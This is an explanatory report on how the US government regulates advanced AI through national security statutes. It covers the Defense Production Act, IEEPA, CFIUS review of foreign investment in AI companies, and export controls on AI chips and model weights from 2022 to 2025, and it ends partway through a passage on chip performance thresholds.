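# National security law as the basis of US AI policy

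## Background: the security statutes and how they differ from ordinary regulation

The US federal government makes most of its policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through national security statutes, which give the president power over defense production, exports, foreign investment and economic dealings with other countries. Congress has passed a few narrow AI laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on advanced AI, and no federal AI law requires a company to test a large model, get a license for it or tell the government that the model exists.

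Four older bodies of law fill some of the gap. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president set priorities for private industry, direct it and gather information from it for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975, reviews foreign investments for security risk. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 covers exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

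Congress did not design any of these statutes as a system for regulating AI, and together they do not form one. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the government could use fifteen existing powers to track and license AI hardware and the training and release of the most capable models. Their short answer was "no", though they ranked the DPA, the export rules and IEEPA among the most promising candidates, with CFIUS lower down. They also thought that a licensing regime for a transformative technology should almost never come from the executive branch alone, an objection that concerns legitimacy more than legal reach.

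### How a federal agency normally regulates

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Congress passes a statute that sets a goal, such as clean air or safe drugs, and some limits, names an agency to carry it out, and leaves the detailed rules to that agency. Those rules then bind the public much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how the agency writes them. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the statute it relies on. Anyone may send written comments, including companies, state governments and private citizens. The agency must consider the comments and publish the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

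After that, someone the rule harms can sue. A court can set the rule aside if it violates the Constitution, if it goes beyond the power that Congress granted, or if the agency skipped a required step. It can also set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency ignored important evidence or gave reasons that do not support its choice. Most challengers make some version of this argument. The judge looks at the record the agency had when it decided, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend the rule with new reasons later. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but since 2024 they have decided for themselves what the statute means.

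This process is slow, and a contested rule can easily take more than a year. But the process leaves a public record of what the agency proposed, who objected and how the agency answered. The Freedom of Information Act, which is in the same part of the law, lets anyone request other government records, except for classified material, trade secrets and anything another statute protects.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not require public comment on a rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency can also skip comment on any subject if it shows good cause, such as an emergency. Neither exception removes the right to sue.

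### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted, and to set deadlines, priorities and procedures. The president can also set terms for some government purchases, within procurement law, and can draw on powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, chiefly over the armed forces and foreign relations.

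The president cannot use an executive order alone to create a new duty for a private company, fine the company for violating it, or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. So a president who wants to make an AI developer hand over test results, or stop selling a model abroad, needs a statute that authorizes the order. An order is also easy to undo, because the next president can revoke it.

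Congress gave the DPA's powers to the president, and in 2012 President Obama delegated most of them to cabinet departments through Executive Order 13603. The Department of Commerce received the power to demand information. The order ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that thinks an agency has disobeyed the order therefore has no case on that ground, and must show that the agency violated the statute or the Constitution.

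### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and modeled it on the laws that had mobilized industry for the Second World War. In 1953 Congress let four of the act's seven titles expire. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, those titles covered the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

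The president holds the power under all three and can use it without a declared emergency. Most uses require a judgment that the action serves "the national defense", a phrase Congress has repeatedly broadened. Bullock and colleagues explain that it now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the act to keep natural gas flowing to California in 2000 and 2001 and to order ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

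**Title I, priorities and allocations.** The president can require a company to accept a defense order it is capable of filling and to put that order ahead of its other business. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the main system for this. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out its procedures. An authorized buyer attaches a rating to an order, and the supplier moves that order up the queue and passes the rating on to its subcontractors. This is mostly routine. Baker's *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) put the Defense Department's use of Title I at more than 300,000 times a year.

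Allocation is the more drastic of the two powers, and sources disagree about how tightly Congress limited it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president cannot use any of Title I without finding that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. But the statute, as Baker quotes it, requires those findings only if the president wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Baker's reading fits the text better, and it leaves the president freer to direct a particular company than the summary suggests. Baker's AI examples were giving the government priority on chip production or on cloud computing in a crisis.

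**Title III (production incentives)** lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy goods or promise to buy them, and subsidize producers. For purchases and subsidies, the president must first personally determine that the product is essential to defense and that industry will not supply it in time without help. Congress normally also has to pass an act if the amount for a given shortfall exceeds $50 million. Title III is now used heavily, mostly for energy and minerals. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in October. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The range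 of uses lends that objection some support, although Congress itself widened the definition that makes them lawful.

**Title VII (general provisions)** contains definitions, procedures and several separate powers. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and bring in unpaid executives from industry. The important part for AI is section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555), which authorizes the president to obtain information from any person, by regulation or subpoena, including reports, records and sworn testimony. The government must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

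BIS has mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries. Its last published survey of the AI sector dates from 1994. President George H. W. Bush was uneasy about even this use of the power. Baker notes that when Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he warned that in peacetime the power "would intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress sometimes misses the renewal date. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not put priority ratings on new contracts but could arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already had a rating, according to law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The information power may survive a lapse because section 4555 extends it "for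 a period of two years thereafter", but this is open to argument because the sunset clause covers that section too.

Congress has since renewed the act for short periods, and it now expires on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap funding bill, contains the change from September 30. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Congress had still not passed another stopgap on November 30.

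The pending DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the law to September 2031 and confine Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If it passed in that form, a president could no longer use Title I priorities on an AI company merely by judging that the national defense called for it. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

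### IEEPA, CFIUS and ECRA

To use IEEPA, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Treasury or Commerce usually issues the rules, which bind anyone under US jurisdiction. Congress derived IEEPA from a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies, partly to limit what presidents could do in peacetime, but the power is still very broad. IEEPA exempts most trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and films, so software companies can at least argue that their products are exempt. An emergency lasts a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely do, so some emergencies have lasted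 for decades.

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, at first with no power to block deals. Accounts date its statutory basis differently because Congress acted in stages. In 1988 Congress added a section to the DPA that let the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and the president delegated the investigations to the committee. In 2007 Congress wrote the committee itself into the statute, which is the date Baker uses. In 2018 it extended review beyond takeovers to some minority investments, including those in companies with critical technologies or sensitive personal data. The committee, which the Treasury chairs, reviews a deal and can negotiate conditions, but only the president can prohibit it. The power binds the buyer and the US business. The committee can review only transactions that involve a foreign investor. The Congressional Research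 Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the CFIUS section among the few in the DPA that the sunset clause does not cover, so it does not expire with the rest.

ECRA is the newest of the four and has the most day-to-day reach. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had lapsed for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, and presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. ECRA gave the rules a permanent statutory basis again, so no emergency is needed. It gives the power to the president, and the Commerce Department exercises it through BIS under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can require a license for an item, a destination, a use or a named customer, and the requirement can extend to foreign-made products that use American technology and to foreign companies that resell them.

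The legal definition of "export" also includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an American company can make a deemed export by showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in its US office.

### Training compute and model weights

Two technical terms, weights and training compute, connect these statutes to AI. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model that uses a trillion weights on every token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations,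 just under the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 reporting rule. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a rough proxy for ability, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, and a fixed threshold does not account for that.

The weights are what a government would try to keep in the country. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Anyone who copies that file and has enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safety restrictions. Someone who only uses the model over the internet receives its answers but not the weights. Export law applies fairly naturally to copying a file, but it is much less clear how it applies to a foreign customer who sends questions to a server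 in Virginia.

### Comment, review, secrecy and penalties

The four laws depart from ordinary procedure in different ways, and the table lists the main rules. Section numbers refer to title 50 of the U.S. Code.

| | Public comment | Court review | Confidentiality | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DPA** | Exempt from the APA's procedures, but with its own comment period of at least 30 days, which an agency can waive for temporary rules (4559) | No exemption from APA review | Information from companies stays secret if they ask or the president deems it confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defense (4555) | For willful refusal to supply information, up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both (4555) |
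| **IEEPA** | No rule of its own; agencies usually rely on the APA's foreign affairs exception | No exemption; a judge may see classified evidence without showing it to the other side (1702) | No general secrecy clause; the president reports to Congress (1703) | Civil: $250,000 or twice the transaction, before inflation. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years (1705) |
| **CFIUS** | Comment on regulations, none on individual reviews (4565(h)) | None of the president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it; other challenges go only to the federal appeals court in Washington (4565(e)) | Filings are secret, with exceptions for legal proceedings, Congress, some governments and consent (4565(c)) | Civil fines under Treasury rules; the president can also block or unwind the deal |
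| **ECRA** | Exempt from the APA, though Congress requires comment when agencies identify "emerging and foundational" technologies (4817, 4821) | Exempt from APA review (4821) | License applications, decisions and enforcement files are secret unless the Secretary of Commerce finds release in the national interest (4820(h)) | Civil: $300,000 or twice the transaction, before inflation. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years (4819) |

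The DPA has a reputation as the law that lets a president commandeer industry, yet on paper it gives a company more procedure than ECRA does. Section 4559 of the U.S. Code takes DPA regulations out of sections 551 to 559 of the APA and then puts a comment period back. An agency that wants to skip it must find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make comment impracticable, publish that finding, and take comments before the rule becomes final. The exemption stops at section 559, so it does not touch sections 701 to 706, where the APA's right to sue is. (The suit has to be against the agency, because courts have held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA.)

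Until 1992, the Defense Production Act excluded nearly everything the government did under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and required only a statement that officials had consulted industry or had a reason not to. Congress narrowed that exclusion in 1992, but chose the broader kind when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. The 2018 act's exclusion, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, removes the "functions exercised" under the act from the APA's comment and hearing rules and from its judicial review provisions (sections 701 to 706).

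That list of exempt sections omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so in principle a journalist can request export control records. In practice, section 4820(h) blocks most such requests because it covers license applications, licenses, BIS's answers to companies about how it classifies their products, and evidence from investigations. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can obtain this information on request, but the committee cannot disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The president must also tell two committees in advance about proposed changes to the EAR. The secrecy requirement binds officials, so section 4820(h) does not stop a company from publishing a letter it has received from BIS.

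Fines are much larger for export violations than under the DPA. The DPA's $10,000 fine, which Congress last raised in 1992 from $1,000, is trivial for a large AI developer. A DPA demand carries weight because individuals can go to prison and a judge can order compliance and punish contempt. For export violations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists an inflation-adjusted civil maximum of $374,474 per violation as of January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all, which may be worse than any fine for a firm with customers worldwide. ECRA restores some ordinary procedure for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose under section 4819 of the U.S. Code only after notice and the chance of a formal hearing. A company that obeys a license requirement but thinks it unjustified gets no such hearing.

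### What an exemption leaves standing

If BIS requires a license for a piece of software, Section 4821 prevents the software's maker from challenging that decision under the APA. In an ordinary APA suit, a company that thought an agency had misjudged a danger could have a judge review the record and argue that the agency's reasons do not fit the evidence.

The company can still bring a constitutional claim. It might argue that the requirement suppresses speech, punishes the company for its views, or takes its property without notice and a chance to respond. Courts do not assume that Congress meant to bar such claims unless it made that very clear, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. The CFIUS statute's ban on review is more direct, because it covers the president's decision itself. Even there, a company can argue that the process leading up to the decision was unfair.

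It can also claim that the official exceeded the statute, which lawyers call acting *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). On this argument, if Congress let BIS control exports and BIS tries to control something that is not an export, BIS is not exercising a function under ECRA, so the exemption does not apply. Such claims are hard to win. Judges generally look for a violation of a clear limit, and they often uphold an action based on a plausible but mistaken reading of the statute. Security statutes contain few clear limits. Section 4555 of the DPA, for instance, lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion".

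The main loss is therefore judicial review of the government's reasons. A court can still ask whether BIS had the power to act and whether it respected the Constitution, but under ECRA it has no general mandate to ask whether BIS's decision was sensible. It is harder to judge from the statutes how much the remaining claims are worth, partly because companies have seldom tested them. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" under the DPA outside CFIUS, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s.

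## Review of foreign investment in US AI companies, 2018 to 2026

CFIUS reviews individual deals, so it examines an AI company only when a foreign investor is acquiring an interest in it. Since the 2018 reform, an interest that falls short of control can be enough.

### Which deals the committee can review

Treasury's regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for a company, such as whether to sell its main assets or dismiss its officers. CFIUS can find that an investor has control even with a stake far below half. The 2018 reform extended CFIUS review to non-controlling stakes in US businesses that develop critical technology, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. A stake of any size can qualify if it gives the investor a board or observer's seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say, beyond voting its shares, in the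 company's important decisions about its technology, infrastructure or data.

Details of people's health, finances or location usually count as sensitive personal data once a business holds them for more than a million people. The developer of a popular chatbot probably meets that threshold, since users tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because CFIUS's power to review an unfiled deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. Clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen the deal unless, for example, a party misled CFIUS or broke the conditions it set. CFIUS reported that in 2025 it identified thousands of possible deals that nobody had filed, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine.

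### From filing to decision

The table gives the stages of a case and the committee's figures for 2025, the latest year available.

| Stage | Time limit | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration (a short form for simpler deals) | 30 days | 140; CFIUS cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 |
| Notice (the full filing), first review | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation, if the review leaves doubts | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114 |
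| Decision by the president | 15 days | 2, both prohibitions |

When time runs short, the parties can ask to withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the time limits. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could not find an adequate remedy or the companies would not accept the one it proposed.

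The usual remedy is a mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept conditions that the government can enforce. CFIUS cleared 15 notices this way in 2025 and was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of the year. The typical terms CFIUS lists include keeping certain technical information from the investor, separating the company's computer networks, keeping some facilities in the United States, and appointing a security officer whom the government approves. Officials can inspect the premises and interview staff. The maximum fine for a serious breach is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

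Some conditions go much further. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the government obtained a "golden share" that, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), gives it consent rights over specified company matters.

If no conditions would resolve the national security risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who can block or unwind it and must announce the decision publicly.

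### How export classification decides who must file

Two kinds of deal require a filing. First, an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government must file before taking 25% or more of the votes in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. Treasury identifies the second kind with a test based on export licensing, which in 2020 replaced its original list of 27 industries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Foreign Investment Declaration for Critical Technologies to Be Based on Export Licensing* describes the change.

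The parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the US business produces, designs, tests or develops a critical technology and would need a US license to export it to the investor, or to anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor. The definition of critical technology consists almost entirely of references to export control lists. The test applies even if nobody plans to export anything. The parties must also ignore most exceptions that would excuse a real exporter from getting a license, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

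Whether a company must file with CFIUS can therefore depend on the investor's country. For example, BIS has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. A company that designs them could have to file before selling a stake to an Emirati fund but not before selling the same stake to a Japanese one.

A foreign investment in a model developer can require a CFIUS filing if the developer's weights, source code or other technology are on an export control list. Running controlled chips in a data center does not trigger this requirement, because the developer did not make the chips. BIS put the weights of the closed models trained with the most compute on the list in January 2025 and abandoned that rule in May. BIS could add a new listing under ECRA without public comment, and any new listing would immediately make some voluntary CFIUS filings mandatory. BIS can also require a license for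 an unlisted item by sending a private letter to one company. Under the text of the definition, such a letter would not make the item a critical technology, so it probably would not trigger a mandatory filing.

### The 2022 and 2025 policies

In September 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14083, which named AI among the fields where a foreign purchase could weaken US technological leadership. It also told CFIUS to consider series of purchases in one sector, since several small deals can together transfer technology that a single deal would not. The order did not give the committee new jurisdiction or change its deadlines. The statute already listed technological leadership as a factor and let the committee consider any others it thought appropriate. The order's main effect was probably to warn investors that an AI company with no defense contracts could still raise a security concern.

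In his America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 2025, President Trump called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and encouragement for investors from allied countries who avoid partnerships with US adversaries, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains. He also told agencies to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements, and proposed working with Congress to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI.

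Treasury is building a fast track for allied investors, the Known Investor Program. Frequent investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that officials have less to find out later. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* summarizes the proposed criteria, which include a history of filings, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries. Treasury has been running a pilot since 2025 with a few investors, whose names it keeps confidential. In September, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the full program should open early in 2027.

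The 2025 figures suggest that the policy has changed little so far. CFIUS imposed or negotiated conditions on 25 notices, the same number as in 2024, and Chinese investors filed 33 notices, up from 26. But monitoring declined. Officials made 40 site visits, down from 79, and CFIUS reported no fines. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* suggests that the decline may reflect more lenient oversight. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) attributes the drop in visits to lapses in federal funding, but the only lapse in 2025 lasted six weeks, which seems too short to halve the year's visits.

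### The cases that became public

The best-known presidential order concerns Musical.ly, a video app from Shanghai with millions of American users. The Chinese company ByteDance bought it in 2017 without filing with CFIUS, then merged it into TikTok, whose machine-learning system chooses what each user sees. CFIUS opened a review about two years after the purchase. In August 2020 Trump gave ByteDance 90 days to divest the assets that supported TikTok in the United States, along with its American users' data. Two weeks later China put this type of recommendation technology under its own export controls, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale. ByteDance sued, the deadline passed, and neither Trump nor Biden enforced the order. Congress passed a separate statute on TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

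In 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a maker of video display equipment that it had bought in 2020. In January 2026 he also blocked a 2024 deal in which HieFo, a company with Chinese owners, bought chip-making assets from the New Jersey company EMCORE. Suirui did not comply with its order, so the Justice Department sued in February 2026. A federal court in Washington rejected Suirui's due process arguments and granted a preliminary injunction. Under *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 appeals court ruling, a company is entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis nevertheless advises companies to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with CFIUS rather than sue.

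The clearest report of a forced sale in the AI chip industry involves Rain AI, a California start-up that designed brain-inspired chips and was backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had led a $25 million funding round in 2022. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that CFIUS had told the fund to unwind the investment and that the fund had sold its shares to a Silicon Valley firm. CFIUS would not comment. CFIUS cannot prohibit a deal itself, and no president issued an order, so the fund presumably chose to sell rather than wait for one. The government has never publicly explained what risk it saw in a small stake in an early-stage company, though Bloomberg linked the case to wider American concern about Gulf investors' ties to China.

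More details emerged about Cerebras, another California chip company, because it was preparing an initial public offering. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, supplied more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy over 22 million of its shares. The companies filed with CFIUS, then changed the deal to non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the filing, arguing that the committee had no jurisdiction over such shares. The review still delayed the offering, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Cerebras announced on March 31, 2025 that it had resolved all open issues with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

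No CFIUS case about a developer of large models appears to have become public in 2026, although foreign state money has reached such companies. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Qatar's sovereign fund joined the company's $65 billion funding round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. This does not mean that CFIUS missed something, since the investors may have taken shares without any of the rights that bring a small stake under review, or the committee may have cleared the investments confidentially.

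### An example: a 9% stake with a board seat

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government agrees to buy 9% of the voting shares of a US model developer whose chatbot has 50 million users. The fund will get one of nine board seats and no veto over company decisions.

The fund would probably not control the developer, but the board seat is enough to give CFIUS jurisdiction over the deal if the developer has critical technology or sensitive personal data. With 50 million users, the developer almost certainly has such data.

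Whether the parties must file is a separate question that depends on export controls. The rule for government-owned investors does not apply, because the fund's 9% stake is below the 25% threshold. If none of the developer's technology is on a control list, filing is voluntary. If BIS has listed the weights and requires a license to send them to the fund's country, the parties must file, even if the contract bars the fund from ever receiving them.

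A cautious developer would file anyway, and would probably submit a full notice. A declaration is quicker, but CFIUS is likely to want more time to review a state-owned investor and an advanced technology. CFIUS might then clear the deal on condition that a government-approved American takes the board seat, that the fund never sees weights, source code or training methods, and that the fund gets permission before buying more shares. If the parties refused these conditions, they could abandon the deal or leave the decision to the president.

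The fund could instead keep its 9% stake but give up the board seat and any right to technical information or a say in decisions. The deal would then fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, however many billions the fund had paid. This limit on jurisdiction makes sense if the worry is that a foreign state will learn secrets or steer the company. It does less to address the influence that can come from a developer's dependence on one investor.

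### What conditions can reach, and what stays secret

The conditions can be far more precise than a general rule. Officials can decide which engineers may talk to the investor and where a company stores its data, then check for years that it complies. But the statute lets them address only risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". CFIUS could bar the Gulf fund from accessing the model's weights, but it would have no clear basis for requiring the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, since that danger would exist without the fund. A rival with only American shareholders could build the same model without any CFIUS review.

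CFIUS also cannot turn the terms of one agreement into a standard for the industry. Two developers with similar investors may work under quite different conditions, and neither can easily find out, because the law requires even the existence of a filing to be kept confidential, with limited exceptions. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents rivals from objecting to lenient agreements and outside researchers from checking whether the conditions work. The public learns of presidential prohibitions, but it learns of other outcomes only when a company discloses them or someone leaks them.

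In its annual report, CFIUS counted 166 cases in 2025 that involved critical technology companies, but the report does not show how many involved AI companies because it sorts cases by standard industry codes, with no category for AI. CFIUS also said it could not give a meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' conclusions about whether foreign countries or companies are following a coordinated strategy to buy critical technology companies.

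## Export controls on AI chips and model weights, 2022 to May 2025

CFIUS can act only when a foreign investor is involved, but export controls apply to the product itself, so BIS can use them on a chip or a file regardless of who owns the company that made it. Export controls have been the main instrument of US policy on AI hardware since 2022, and in January 2025 BIS tried to extend them to AI model weights.

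### How the EAR control an item

BIS has jurisdiction over an item only if it is "subject to the EAR". Everything in the United States qualifies, with some exclusions, and so does everything of US origin anywhere. A foreign-made product qualifies if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. It can also qualify under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology or in plants that depend on American equipment. A Taiwanese factory that makes AI chips on American machines may therefore need a license from BIS to ship them to China. BIS used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

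The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 (3 for electronics, A for equipment). Each entry lists the reasons for the control, and the regulations specify which countries each reason applies to, so a chip that needs a license for China may go to Japan without one.

An item that needs no license for its destination may still need one because of its buyer or its use. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and other organizations that it considers a risk, and most exports to them require a license. Other provisions cover uses such as missiles, chemical weapons and military intelligence. These use-based controls generally apply only if the exporter knows about the forbidden use or has good reason to suspect it. The Congressional Research Service points out that this limits a company's liability when its chips are diverted.

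An exporter who needs a license must apply to BIS unless an exception covers the export. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, and a disagreement among the agencies can go up to the president. BIS sets a starting position for each kind of case. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, officials refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

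### Deemed exports, published information and remote use

The deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign employee as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects staff on temporary visas. It does not cover hardware, so an employee can use a restricted chip in the office without triggering it. Unless BIS exempts deemed exports from a new control, as it sometimes does, a control on an AI developer's technology applies inside the developer's own offices, where many of the researchers may be foreign citizens.

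Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes most published technology and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer that lets anyone download and share a model's weights therefore takes them outside the EAR, and BIS cannot require a license for copies that later reach China. The exclusion does not apply to chips, which are physical goods.

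BIS also long accepted that foreign customers could use American software over the internet without an export taking place. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the agency took this view of cloud software, provided the customer received no technology or source code. By that reasoning, letting a foreigner chat with a model on an American server is not an export. The industry relied on the opinions until June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that treated access to its models as an export.

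### The August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD

BIS can impose a license requirement without writing a rule. Several provisions of the EAR let it inform a company that certain exports now need a license because they risk reaching a forbidden user. Officials can do this orally and follow up in writing within two working days. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not normally publish it.

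The government first used such letters on a large scale for AI in August 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, disclosed in a securities filing that the government had told it on August 26 of a new license requirement for exports to China and Russia (quoted in Shacknews, *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*). The requirement covered the A100, then widely used to train AI models, its successor, the H100, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips (Converge Digest, *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100*). Nvidia's rival AMD reported new restrictions on the same day, and Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

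Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) identifies the legal basis as section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries. The law firm noted that BIS rarely sent letters imposing this requirement. BIS did not have to show that any particular Chinese customer was military, and the letter in effect covered every buyer in the country.

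The public learned of the requirement five days later, and only because Nvidia had to tell its shareholders about a material loss. A privately held company could have received the same letter without disclosing it. Chip designers that had not received a letter could still sell comparable chips until BIS closed that gap with a general rule six weeks later.

### The October 2022 rule

BIS had been working on the rule since the spring of 2022, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and used nearly every type of control in the EAR:

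- It added advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chip-making machines to the control list.
- It required a license for many other items if the exporter knew that they were for a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China.
- It created two foreign direct product rules, so that chips made abroad with American technology fell under the same restrictions, and applied one of them to certain companies on the Entity List.
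- It required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American product was involved.

The last of these restricted people's work as well as goods. BIS reasoned that because China deliberately mixes civilian and military development, an American engineer often cannot tell what a chip is for. The rule therefore required a license even if the engineer did not know the final use. BIS reviewed most applications for China under a presumption of denial.

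### The chip threshold in numbers

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP).

BIS regulations define a chip's TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's maximum speed in trillions of steps per second, where each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Bit length is the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip is working on. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of 2, and TPP is the published speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

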